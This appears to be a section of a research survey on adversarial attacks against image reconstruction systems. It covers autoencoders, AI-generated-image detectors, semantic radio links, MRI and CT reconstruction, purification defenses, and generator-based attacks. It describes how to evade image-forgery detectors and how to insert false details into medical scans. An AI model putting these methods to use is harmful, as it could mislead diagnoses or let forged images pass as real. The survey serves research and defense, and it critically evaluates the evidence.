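When the HMC correction was in place and the attacker knew about it, GRILL's advantage over the strongest baseline grew to as much as 102% on NVAE and 78% on a β-VAE. The correction still reduced the total damage, but it protected less than tests with weaker attacks would have suggested.

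None of these attacks was targeted at a particular output, so they don't show how much better a targeted attack could become. Fading gradients could explain why the VAE-loss attack produced about 5 zeros on SVHN, while the latent attack, which does not go through the decoder, produced 85. They could also explain the blurred outputs that Tabacof and colleagues obtained. But on CelebA the attack through the decoder did better, which counts against this explanation. A fair test would be to run a targeted version of GRILL on the autoencoders that resisted earlier targeted attacks.

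### When damage is enough

Sometimes an attacker can get what he wants without choosing the picture. Some detectors of AI-generated images pass each image through an autoencoder and take a low reconstruction error as a sign that an AI model made it. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two ways to raise that error within a fixed budget. The first maximises ‖E(x) − E(x + η)‖₂, the distance that a perturbation η moves the latent vector, to push it into a region from which the decoder reconstructs badly. The second maximises

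LPIPS(x + η, D(E(x + η))),

where LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look. It compares the altered image with its own reconstruction, so it raises the error directly.

Neither attack controls what the reconstruction looks like. But the detector can only label an image real or AI-generated, so making it mislabel an AI-generated image gives the attacker the label they want.

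## Do targeted attacks work when a classifier reads the reconstruction?

An attacker can change the label a classifier gives to a reconstruction if they compute the gradient through every network between the image and the label. It is less clear how often they can choose the new label, because most researchers who attacked such systems counted any wrong label as a success.

Kos and colleagues used a classifier only to judge their reconstructions. Here the classifier is part of the system under attack, and the attacker only needs to make it output the target label.

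### From image to label

Between the encoder and the decoder, the compressed code crosses a radio channel, or just a bottleneck where the system keeps only a few numbers. A classifier then labels the rebuilt picture. A perturbation can disappear at any of these stages:

- The encoder may give the clean and the altered image almost the same code.
- Noise in the channel may be larger than the change in the code.
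- The decoder may turn both codes into the same picture, since it has learned to draw typical images.
- The classifier may ignore whatever is left, especially if its designers trained it on reconstructions.

Let A be the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction step, from input pixels to output pixels. A small perturbation δ then reaches the classifier as roughly Aδ. If g is the gradient of the target label's loss at the reconstruction, the loss changes by about

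g · (Aδ) = (Aᵀg) · δ.

By the chain rule, Aᵀg is the gradient with respect to the original image, and backpropagation computes it by passing g back through the decoder and then the encoder. The best targeted step within an L∞ budget of ε is therefore −ε · sign(Aᵀg). An attacker who has only the classifier leaves out Aᵀ and computes g at the original image instead of at the reconstruction the classifier receives.

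Suppose the bottleneck replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average. The two pixels are equal in the clean image, so the clean reconstruction is perfect, and g is (0.3, −0.2). An attacker who uses only the classifier's gradient lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by ε. Their average stays the same, so the classifier receives the clean image and the attack has no effect. An attacker who uses the gradient through the full chain, Aᵀg = (0.05, 0.05), lowers both pixels by ε, which reduces the target's loss by 0.1ε. The first attack would have reduced the loss by 0.5ε if the classifier had read the image directly, so the bottleneck removes four fifths of that effect even when the attacker uses the right gradient.

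A targeted attack may succeed even if the autoencoder has a narrow bottleneck. If an encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers, small perturbations can change the reconstruction in at most 40 independent directions. But ten logits have only nine independent differences between them, so 40 directions may be enough to move a digit classifier to the chosen label. Whether the attack works then depends on how large a perturbation each direction requires.

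The attacker cannot know the channel noise in advance, but can simulate it many times and average the gradients. This is similar to averaging over sample images when the attacker cannot see the input.

### Digits sent over a radio link

A conventional transmitter compresses an image, adds an error-correcting code and is designed to deliver every bit intact. In semantic communication, the encoder turns the image directly into a radio signal, and the designers accept some errors in the rebuilt picture as long as it keeps the meaning of the original, such as whether a security camera has filmed an intruder. A classifier at the receiver often checks this.

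Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, built such a system for MNIST digits. They trained the autoencoder to reduce the picture's mean squared error, with a penalty when the classifier's loss rose above a threshold. They then retrained the classifier on the reconstructions and repeated both steps over several rounds. In the main test, the code had 40 numbers and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 5 dB, meaning the signal was about three times as powerful as the noise. Without an attack, the mean squared error was 0.019.

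They attacked the image with a single FGSM step, computed through the autoencoder and the classifier together. At a strength of 0.3, the untargeted attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 11%, a success rate of 89%. The mean squared error rose to 0.09, which they consider small. They conclude that the pictures may still look like the originals even though the classifier can no longer classify them correctly.

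The numbers don't support that conclusion well. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a strength of 0.3 is almost a third of the full range. MNIST's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a uniform grey picture would have a mean squared error of about 0.095. By this measure, the attacked reconstructions were hardly closer to the digits than a blank picture. The paper doesn't specify whether it measures error against the clean image or the altered one. If it uses the altered one, a decoder that removed the perturbation completely could also have an error of 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. An accuracy of 11% is about what guessing would give, and could result equally well from ruined pictures or a fooled classifier.

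Sagduyu and colleagues measured how often targeted attacks caused each digit to receive each possible wrong label. One of their two summaries averages the success rates for the best target for each true digit, and the other takes the rate for the easiest true digit for each target. Both are best-case figures in Carlini and Wagner's sense. For example, if an attacker who wants a "0" succeeded with 60% of the 6s but only 5% of each of the other eight digits, the second summary would record 60% for that target, while the average over all nine digits would be 11%.

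Even with this favourable counting, they describe the untargeted attack as easier and more effective. Their results do show that one gradient step can turn some digits into certain others through an encoder, a noisy channel and a decoder. That is better than the 1% that Liu and colleagues got from a single targeted step on photographs, but this test had ten labels instead of a thousand, and the attacker could choose both the digit and the target. The test gives no success rate for a pair fixed in advance.

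The reconstruction error was nearly the same for the targeted and untargeted attacks, as expected, because each FGSM step moves the pixels by the same amount and the attacks differ only in the signs. So an operator who monitors this error could perhaps tell that something is wrong, but not whether the attacker got the label he wanted.

Sagduyu and colleagues also added untargeted perturbations to the received signal, just before the decoder. These attacks needed much less power than ordinary jamming with random noise, and they worked best when combined with a perturbation of strength 0.1 on the image. The image perturbation must therefore have partly survived the encoder and the channel.

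### Does training on a noisy channel help?

The designers of these systems train them with simulated channel noise, and Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, argue that this gives some protection against attacks. A decoder that produces good pictures from noisy signals can't react strongly to small changes in them. If G is the most that the decoder can stretch any change in the signal, an attacker who wants to cause a squared error of D needs a power of at least

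(√D/G − √(Nσ²))²,

where N is the number of values sent and σ² is the noise power in each. The bound applies when the first term is the larger one. If √D is 6 and √(Nσ²) is 1, the attacker needs a power of at least 4 when G is 2, and at least 25 when G is 1.

The link between noise training and a small G is weaker than the argument implies. Random noise spreads over all directions, so training against it limits the decoder's total sensitivity, whereas an attacker looks for the most sensitive direction. With 768 values, as in the paper's image tests, two decoders could pass on the same amount of random noise while one was up to 768 times easier to attack than the other. The derivation also assumes that the picture would be perfect without noise, but compressed images are imperfect even without it.

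Their experiments are more convincing. They sent CIFAR-10 photographs at an SNR of 12 dB and looked for the weakest attack that reduced the PSNR to 15 dB. The semantic system withstood about 14 times as much attack power as a conventional one with standard compression and error correction. They used a different attack for each system, so the ratio depends partly on how good each attack was. They did not run a classifier on the reconstructions, and the attacks were untargeted.

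The attacker in this study changes the signal after the encoder. An attacker who changes the source image works through the encoder, and noise that enters later does much less to make the encoder smooth. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the source image using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacks were FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and 20-step PGD with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, at SNRs from −5 to 20 dB. An undefended system was vulnerable to PGD even when the channel was good. Accuracy fell as the budget grew, and it was generally lower when the channel faded at random than when it only added noise.

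Their system sends two complementary codes in the space of one. It drops the numbers most sensitive to attack, gives more weight to whichever code seems more reliable, and cleans up the result with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Under PGD, its largest accuracy gains across the test conditions were about 38 percentage points over the undefended system and 13 points over the best rival defence.

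All the attacks were untargeted. They raised the error of the picture, the classifier's loss for the true label, or a mixture of the two. Fallahreyhani and colleagues leave attacks designed around the individual parts of their defence to future work. Such attacks matter here because the system keeps or drops each value with a hard cut-off and rounds the number of cleaning steps. Neither operation has a useful gradient, so PGD may have been weaker than it looked. But the system also beat its rivals against NES, which estimates gradients from a network's outputs and doesn't need to differentiate through it.

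### Rebuilding the image to remove the attack

If a reconstruction can lose a perturbation by accident, a defender can put one in front of a classifier on purpose. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, do this with a GAN trained on clean images. For each image x that arrives, Defense-GAN searches for the latent vector z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂²,

where G is now the generator, and passes G(z) to the classifier. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points and keeps the best result. The generator has only learned to draw clean images, so it should reproduce the digit and leave out the adversarial noise. The search should not run for too long, however. After too many steps, the generator starts to copy some of the perturbation, and accuracy under attack falls.

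Samangouei and colleagues tested four MNIST classifiers with a budget of 0.3. In a transfer attack, the attacker trained a substitute network and ran FGSM on it. Accuracy fell to between 21% and 81% without a defence, and Defense-GAN restored it to between 88% and 94%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, Defense-GAN restored accuracy to only 37% to 59%, but a budget of 0.3 makes those pictures hard even for people to recognise. With a budget of 0.1, one classifier protected by Defense-GAN still labelled 88% of them correctly.

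These recovery rates date from 2018, and the same experiments give reason to distrust the most impressive ones. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under FGSM for Defense-GAN and for MagNet, an older defence that rebuilds each image with an ordinary autoencoder. The white-box attacker could compute gradients through both the defence and the classifier.

| Classifier | Defense-GAN, white-box | Defense-GAN, transfer | MagNet, white-box | MagNet, transfer |
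|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 91–93% | 19.1% | 67–69% |
| B | 95.6% | 88–91% | 8.2% | 46–57% |
| C | 98.9% | 92–94% | 16.3% | 68–76% |
| D | 98.0% | 92–93% | 9.4% | 61–68% |

As the chain rule predicts, MagNet removes part of a perturbation that comes from another network but gives almost no protection once the attacker differentiates through the autoencoder. Attacks on Defense-GAN were less successful when the attacker had more information. An attacker with full access can always train a substitute and run the transfer attack too, so this result must come from poor gradients in the white-box test rather than real robustness.

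To attack Defense-GAN through the chain rule, one has to backpropagate through all 200 steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues present this as a strength, and report that classifier A's accuracy under FGSM was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. Part of that difference may come from better reconstructions, since longer searches also help on clean images. But a longer search also makes the gradient harder to use, and Carlini and Wagner's work on defensive distillation showed how easily people mistake a hard-to-use gradient for a defence.

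An attacker could avoid the loop by searching the generator's latent vectors for a picture that resembles x but that the classifier gives the target label. Defense-GAN looks for the closest picture the generator can produce, and the submitted picture is already one of those, so it should come through almost unchanged. The attack depends on such a picture existing within the budget, which nothing in the generator's training rules out. All the attacks in the paper were untargeted, so its recovery rates don't measure how well Defense-GAN resists targeted ones.

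### Purifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification replaces the search with noise. The defender adds random noise to the image and lets a diffusion model remove it step by step. The noisy version is

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

where n is standard random noise and a is between 0 and 1. A smaller a drowns more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the picture, which the model then has to invent.

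With a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 shrinks slightly to about 0.03, less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. In the earlier example of a linear model reading a 224 × 224 colour image, the perturbation would still move the score about 37 times as far as the noise typically does. The noise alone is therefore not enough, and the defence depends on the diffusion model removing the perturbation along with the noise.

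Meleti, Pittala and Puligundla (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Guard from Adversarial Attacks using Stable Diffusion*, passed attacked images through Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, before classifying them. The success rate of PGD fell from 90.8% to 4.2%, and that of FGSM from 71.7% to 8.8%. They call this a white-box test, but the attacks used gradients from the classifier only, not the diffusion model. The paper gives no perturbation budget for the test, and the attacks were untargeted, so the figures mainly show that a reconstruction can remove most of the effect of an attack that doesn't account for it.

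Meleti and colleagues argue that the many denoising steps make the process hard to attack, which resembles the argument for Defense-GAN's long search. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a long chain of diffusion steps does not reliably prevent attacks. Ordinary backpropagation stores the result of every step, so its memory use grows with the length of the chain. Jiang, Yi and colleagues instead treat the steps as a differential equation and solve a second equation backwards to find the gradient, which takes the same amount of memory however many steps there are. With these gradients, PGD succeeded against a process that turns an image into noise and back.

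That process is deterministic, whereas purification adds fresh noise each time, so an attacker trying to defeat purification must also average over many noise samples. Jiang and colleagues found that purification gave little protection to the detectors of AI-generated images that they attacked. But purification may be unusually unsuitable for these detectors, because it replaces every image with the output of a diffusion model, which is what they are supposed to recognise. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well purification protects an ordinary classifier.

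### Detectors with only two answers

Jiang and colleagues attacked three methods that label an image "real" or "generated" according to its reconstruction error. Each method was trained separately on images from four generators, which gave twelve detectors. When the attacker had full access to the detector, 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all twelve to nearly zero. When the attacker knew neither the method nor the training data and had to transfer the perturbation from another detector, the average accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

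The detector has only two labels, so any error gives the attacker the label he wants. The near-total success with full access is therefore a targeted success, but of the easiest kind. These results are weak evidence of how often an attacker could force one chosen label out of many.

The transfer results need careful interpretation because half of the test images were real and half were generated. A detector that gives every image the same answer therefore scores exactly 50%. One of the three methods, AEROBLADE, averaged 50.00% with no variation across the training sources, so it probably gave every image the same answer. In that case, every attempt to pass off a generated image as real succeeded if the answer was "real" and failed if it was "generated".

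## Can an attack place a chosen detail in a reconstructed medical scan?

An attacker who has the reconstruction method and a patient's measurements can alter a chosen region of a scan, sometimes enough to suggest a different diagnosis. It is less certain that the attacker can choose what appears there. In 2026, researchers tried to make two networks add a white line to MRI scans. The scans changed, but the published results don't show that the line appeared as intended.

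### From measurements to a picture

An MRI scanner measures how strongly each of many wave patterns is present in a slice of the body. Researchers call the full grid of these measurements k-space. If the scanner records all of it, an inverse Fourier transform turns it into a picture. A faster scan may record only a quarter or an eighth of the grid. The forward model describes this process:

y = Ax + e,

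where x is the true picture, e is noise, and A takes the Fourier transform of x and keeps only the recorded part. The same equation describes CT, except that A adds up how much X-ray radiation the body absorbs along each beam. Reconstruction runs the model backwards, from y to x, which makes it an inverse problem.

With fewer measurements than pixels, many pictures fit the same data. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the scanner records only their sum, 1.0. Both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) fit. Their difference, (−0.3, 0.3), sums to zero, so adding it to a picture doesn't change the data. All the differences with this property form the kernel of the measurement matrix A.

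Every reconstruction method needs an assumption to choose among the pictures that fit the measurements. Total variation (TV) minimisation, a classical method, favours pictures in which neighbouring pixels differ little. A neural network learns from earlier scans what a likely picture looks like. One such network, the UNet, cleans up the rough picture produced by setting the missing measurements to zero. Another, the VarNet, also includes steps that adjust the picture to agree better with the measurements.

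The attacker perturbs the k-space measurements y. Nobody looks at these directly, so researchers usually call a perturbation small if it is comparable to the scanner's noise or barely changes the rough picture.

### Asking for a white line

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, start from the network's clean reconstruction F(z) of the k-space data z. They draw a short white line in the centre to make a target picture t, and mark the region of the line with a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. They then look for the perturbation δ that minimises

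‖m ⊙ (F(z + δ) − t)‖₂² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖₂² / ‖1 − m‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel and ‖m‖₁ is the number of pixels in the region. The first term is the mean squared error inside the region, and it falls as the line appears. The second is the mean squared error everywhere else, and it rises if the rest of the scan changes. Because each term is an average, a pixel outside a small region counts for very little. If the region has 100 of a picture's 102,400 pixels, an error in one of them costs about 1,000 times as much as the same error in a pixel elsewhere.

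The attack is the basic iterative method with a random start, usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes 150 steps of size 10⁻⁷ within an L∞ budget of 10⁻⁶ and changes only the real part of each measurement. The attacker doesn't need a fully sampled scan for reference and can use anything they can draw as the target. Buğday and colleagues suggest copying a torn meniscus from another patient's knee, but they tested only lines.

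They attacked pretrained networks on fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain scans. Single-coil data comes from one receiver, while multi-coil data comes from several receivers that each pick up a different part of the body. The table gives their averages. The input column compares the rough pictures before and after the attack, and the other columns do the same for the networks' reconstructions.

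| Network and scans | PSNR, inputs | PSNR, reconstructions | SSIM, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, single-coil knee | 55.60 dB | 34.24 dB | 0.95 |
| UNet, multi-coil knee | 50.35 dB | 28.48 dB | 0.82 |
| UNet, multi-coil brain | 61.72 dB | 26.00 dB | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 dB | 31.70 dB | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 dB | 41.72 dB | 0.98 |

The inputs are almost identical, with an SSIM that rounds to 1.00 in every row. On brain scans, the drop in PSNR means the typical change in the image was about 60 times larger after the UNet than before it, and about 8 times larger after the VarNet. This amplification alone doesn't show that the attacker's chosen line appeared in the reconstruction.

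### Did the line appear?

Buğday and colleagues report, as evidence of success, that the objective almost always ended at around 10⁻⁸ or less. The objective is in squared pixel values, so whether 10⁻⁸ is small depends on the pixels' brightness, which seems to be very low.

The single-coil knee scans give an approximate upper limit on the brightest value in the rough picture. An input PSNR of 55.60 dB means that the attack changed the picture by about 0.17% of that value. No measurement moved by more than 10⁻⁶, and a Fourier transform with the usual scaling preserves the root-mean-square size of a change, so the change in the picture is also at most about 10⁻⁶, and the brightest value is at most about 0.0006. The brain scans also suggest a small brightest value. A PSNR of 26 dB is a difference of about 5% of the brightest value. If most of that difference lies outside the line, an objective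 of 10⁻⁸ is possible only when the brightest value is below about 0.002.

If the attack does nothing, the rest of the scan is unchanged, so the objective is the squared difference between the white line and the tissue where the line should be. That is 9 × 10⁻⁸ if the line is 0.0003 brighter than the tissue, and 10⁻⁸ if it is 0.0001 brighter. A final value near 10⁻⁸ could therefore mean that the attack failed completely. The objective's starting value or the error inside the mask would show whether it did, but the paper reports neither.

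The UNet's average SSIM of 0.68 on brain scans shows damage well outside the line. Suppose the line is 3 pixels wide and 50 long in a 320 × 320 picture, and SSIM uses 7 × 7 pixel windows. Only about 500 of the roughly 100,000 windows touch the line. Even if all of them scored 0, the average would be about 0.995. Buğday and colleagues acknowledge that inserting the line often distorts the scan far beyond the mask. The SSIM scores have a standard deviation of 0.34, so the damage varied greatly from scan to scan.

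In the VarNet brain scans, by contrast, the added line was probably faint or incomplete in a typical scan, unless it was shorter than about 30 pixels. A fully drawn line of 100 pixels, brighter than the tissue by half the image's intensity range, would by itself limit the PSNR to about 36 dB, but the average was 41.72 dB. An SSIM of 0.98 is consistent with either a small, cleanly inserted line or almost no effect.

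The paper reports neither a targeted success rate nor a radiologist's reading. Buğday and colleagues themselves marked the suspicious areas in their example images, which include false brain folds and distorted knee joints. Such errors could be more dangerous than a white line, but the attacker did not choose them.

The printed pseudocode also clips the real part of every measurement to between 0 and 1. K-space data has many negative values there, and removing them would change the input far more than the budget allows. The high input PSNR suggests that the perturbed inputs in the table were not clipped this way.

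Buğday and colleagues also tried to detect the attack by comparing each network reconstruction with a TV reconstruction of the same data. PSNR, SSIM and a normalised error had nearly the same distributions with and without the attack, so no threshold could reliably separate attacked reconstructions from clean ones. Whole-image scores like these would also miss a small false detail.

### Choosing the region but not the result

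In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) attacked smaller versions of the same two types of network, without a target picture. They maximised the reconstruction error inside boxes that experts had drawn around injuries in knee scans. They call the attack "targeted" because it aims at a region, but it is untargeted by the definition used for classifiers, since any large error counts as success.

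The attack used 10 steps of PGD and allowed noise of up to 2.5% of the size of each coil's measurements, which is similar to the scanner's own noise. A senior radiologist helped interpret the results. In one knee with a mild ligament sprain, the attacked UNet reconstruction looked like an acute injury, while the VarNet reconstruction could be mistaken for an old tear. In another knee, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a doctor might miss the rupture. Attacking the whole image did much less harm to the injured area.

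These examples are better evidence of medical harm than the white line, because a radiologist took part. They also show that the attacker had little control, since the same objective produced reconstructions suggesting a different misdiagnosis for each network. Small rotations of the patient had a similar but weaker effect. At one angle of just under 5 degrees, a sprain looked like a possible tear in the UNet's reconstruction.

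Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) came closer to a chosen result in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*. They cut out the part of a chest scan that contains a nodule and passed it to a classifier that labels nodules as benign or malignant. They then used PGD to perturb the X-ray measurements until the label flipped. The attack almost always succeeded, on both classical and neural-network reconstruction methods, and barely changed the rest of the scan.

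The classifier was trained to resist small perturbations, because an ordinary classifier might change its label without any visible change in the nodule. There are only two labels, so changing the label is again the easiest kind of targeted success. The attack was optimised against the same classifier that was used to evaluate the result, so a radiologist might not agree with the new label.

### What the measurements can hide

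Let x be the image of a healthy patient, d a false detail such as a small tumour, and A the linear forward model that maps an image to its measurements. If the patient really had the tumour, the measurements would be A(x + d) = Ax + Ad. An attacker who adds Ad to the healthy patient's measurements therefore produces the same data as a real tumour would, so any method that would reconstruct the real tumour correctly must also show the false one. The attacker needs only the forward model for this, not gradients.

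The required perturbation is small if d is close to the kernel. Suppose d has size 1 and Ad has size 0.01. A method that reconstructs both patients correctly must turn a change of 0.01 in the measurements into a change of 1 in the image. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to explain why accurate networks can be unstable. A more stable method would have to reconstruct at least one of the two patients incorrectly, perhaps by missing the real tumour.

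Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, show that the same mechanism affects TV minimisation. They maximised the change within a small disk in synthetic pictures of ellipses, tried 64 positions for the disk, and kept the one that gave the tallest false spike. When the scanner recorded about a sixth of k-space, TV made the spike roughly six times as tall as in the perturbation. Their theory predicts this factor for an isolated bright pixel. Such a pixel is spread over all frequencies, so keeping a sixth of them leaves a spike a sixth as tall. A method that recovers sparse details exactly then restores the spike to its full height.

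In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that a method can wrongly transfer a detail into a scan only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurements. If every reconstruction is realistic and agrees with the measurements to within the noise, the size of a transferred detail has an upper limit, which depends on the scanner, the noise and the set of possible pictures. Any method that is very stable, or that gives nearly the same answer each time, will inevitably produce small false details. A plain UNet doesn't have to agree with the measurements, so the upper limit doesn't apply to it.

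### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT and concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstructions. For several networks, they found barely visible perturbations that caused severe errors. Classical methods handled the same perturbed data well, but the researchers had computed the perturbations only for the networks, so the classical methods faced only a transfer attack.

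Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked total variation (TV) minimisation directly by writing its solver as a series of steps that backpropagation can pass through. They trained more than 25 networks on tasks that included digits, ellipses and fastMRI knees. In every setting, some networks were at least as robust as TV, measured by L2 image error. Perturbations made for TV did not transfer to the networks, but those made for a network also produced false ellipses in TV's reconstructions. They infer that these ellipses were real features of the altered measurements, not artefacts of the network.

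They credit much of this robustness to adding random noise to the training measurements. When one network was trained without that noise, its error rose sharply once the adversarial noise reached about 15% of the signal. They suspect that the networks in the earlier study were also trained without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues note that one of their unstable networks, AUTOMAP, was trained with noisy measurements.

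Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, computed separate perturbations for a UNet, a VarNet, a classical sparsity method and an untrained network fitted to each scan. They used 10 knee scans and tried every perturbation on all four methods. The UNet and the classical method were each vulnerable to their own perturbations but only mildly affected by the other's. They warn against ranking the methods, since PGD may find the worst perturbation for one and miss it for another.

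The classical methods did better in Gandikota and colleagues' CT experiments. The table shows the average PSNR against the true scan before and after a 20-step untargeted attack with a budget of 1% of the measurements' range.

| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection (classical) | 30.37 dB | 25.18 dB |
| TV minimisation (classical) | 31.62 dB | 25.20 dB |
| UNet after back-projection | 35.47 dB | 18.39 dB |
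| Learned gradient descent | 34.55 dB | 21.14 dB |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.73 dB | 9.47 dB |

Learned primal-dual was the most accurate network on clean data but the least stable under attack. Even its badly distorted reconstructions agreed fairly well with the measurements, which would be expected if much of the error lay near the kernel of the forward operator.

The attack in this table, which used a separate perturbation for each scan, was weaker than it could have been. Gandikota and colleagues also built a single perturbation for 100 scans at once, and it lowered the PSNR further for every method, to 7.19 dB for learned primal-dual. The best separate perturbations would do at least as much damage as the shared one. The shared perturbation worked almost as well on 100 new scans, so an attacker who only wants to ruin a CT image doesn't need that patient's measurements.

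The ranking also depends on how researchers measure the damage. Alaifari and colleagues used the height of the false spike to compare TV with two of the networks from Genzel's study. With perturbations at 0.5% of the signal, the networks amplified the spike about 7 times and TV about 6 times. At 10%, the networks amplified it less than 2 times, while TV still amplified it close to 6 times. This fits the argument in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) that networks struggle to be both very accurate and stable under tiny noise but can be very robust when the noise is large.

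Vulnerability to attack also depends on which measurements the scanner takes. When Genzel and colleagues switched from radial lines in k-space to the parallel lines of the original fastMRI challenge, both TV minimization and a neural network became easier to attack, even though the scanner recorded more data.

The 2026 papers don't settle the dispute. Buğday and colleagues call the networks highly unstable and expect classical methods not to hallucinate, but they never computed an attack on TV. Iagaru and colleagues attribute false details to the missing measurements rather than to any particular type of model. Overall, the studies don't support a general ranking. Some networks are much less stable than TV, while others, usually trained with noise, are at least as stable under the same kind of attack.

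### Errors without an attacker

Darestani and colleagues point out that an MRI scanner is a closed system, with no obvious way for an attacker to interfere. They and other researchers use attacks mainly to find out how badly a reconstruction could go wrong.

Buğday and colleagues warn that ordinary noise could produce the same errors. Noise of the right size is common, but to cause those errors it also has to point in the right direction. With 100,000 measurements, a random perturbation typically has only about 0.3% of its length along any one chosen direction. Genzel and colleagues found that random noise as large as their strongest attacks on knee scans did not impair their networks. Some networks are more fragile, though. Gottschling and colleagues got a false dark area from one MRI network by adding random noise to its input, even with a single noise sample.

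Learned reconstructions also make mistakes in clinical use. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction product for faster MRI, that found new artefacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, although 94.5% had good or fair image quality. Some artefacts resembled disease, but other images from the same examinations showed that there was no lesion. The study compared accelerated scans with standard ones, so the artefacts may be due as much to the missing measurements as to the network.

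## How do generator-based attacks work?

A generator-based attack trains a neural network to produce adversarial examples, so the attacker does most of the computing before having an image to attack. PGD starts a new search for every image, whereas a trained generator needs only one forward pass. Most generators take the clean image as input. A few start from random noise instead, but then the resulting image has no known correct label, and a person has to label it by eye.

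### Paying for the search once

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g that takes a clean image x and outputs an adversarial one, g(x). They chose the weights of g to minimise, over all training images, the sum of

β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), r).

The first term grows as the output differs more from the clean image. The second grows as the output of the classifier f differs more from r, the result the attacker wants, and β balances the two. Most later methods keep this form, although some require the output to be hard to tell from a real image instead of close to the clean one. Kos and colleagues minimised a similar sum to attack autoencoders, but they adjusted the pixels of one image at a time, whereas the attacker here adjusts the weights of g, which can then be used on any image.

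Whether a generator saves time depends on how many images the attacker attacks and how slow the alternative is. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial MNIST digits in 1.8 seconds with PGD and 0.2 seconds with their generator, AT-GAN, not counting training. If training took an hour, AT-GAN would have to produce over two million digits before it saved any time.

Generators save much more time on photographs. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* reports that a 300-step attack with the logit loss takes about 3.9 seconds per image, while its generator, C-GSP, takes about 0.015 seconds. Even if training took a full day, the generator would save time overall after about 22,000 images.

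A trained generator also works without access to the classifier. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the classifier's weights only to train the generator. However, the generator learns the weaknesses of one particular classifier. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators made the classifier it had trained against output the chosen digit 82.5% of the time, but succeeded only 8% to 29% of the time on four others. The rate was 15.7% on one that differed from the original only in its random initial weights. Retraining a classifier from scratch may therefore prevent most of the attack's successes. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, training the generator against several networks at once makes it more effective on other classifiers.

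An attacker who can query the classifier but never has its weights can train a substitute that imitates its answers. Xiao and colleagues initially trained the substitute on ordinary images, but it was unreliable on adversarial ones, which it had never seen. They then alternated between updating the generator against the current substitute and correcting the substitute with the real classifier's answers to the generator's latest images. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, this raised the success rate from 10% and 13% to 79% and 82%.

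### One training step

C-GSP handles many target classes with one generator. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 32 clean images at random, and a random target class for each.
2. Convert each class into a list of numbers, and give it to the generator together with the image.
3. Turn the generator's output h into a perturbation δ = ε · tanh(h), which can never exceed the budget ε.
4. Add δ to the image, pass the result to the classifier, and compute the cross-entropy for the target class.
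5. Backpropagate through the classifier and the generator, and change only the generator's weights.

If θ is one of those weights and x* is the adversarial image, the last step uses

∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂x*ᵢ) · (∂x*ᵢ/∂θ),

where the sum covers all pixel values. The first factor is the pixel gradient that FGSM or PGD would use at x*. A gradient attack changes the pixels directly, while training passes the gradient on to the weights that produced them.

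In the earlier three-pixel example, the gradient of the target's loss was (0.03, −0.4, −0.001). Suppose raising θ brightens the first pixel at a rate of 2 and the second at a rate of 1, and doesn't change the third. The loss then changes at a rate of 0.06 − 0.4 = −0.34, so raising θ helps the attack on this image. If the rate for another image in the batch is +0.10, the average is −0.12, and training raises θ even though this weakens the attack on the second image. A universal perturbation involves the same compromise, but a generator takes each image as input and can learn to treat the two differently.

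Because of such compromises, a generator cannot do better on the classifier it trained against than the best separate perturbation for each image within the same budget. Yang and colleagues suggest that any advantage on other networks arises because a gradient attack overfits to one image and one network, while a generator has to find patterns that work across a whole training set.

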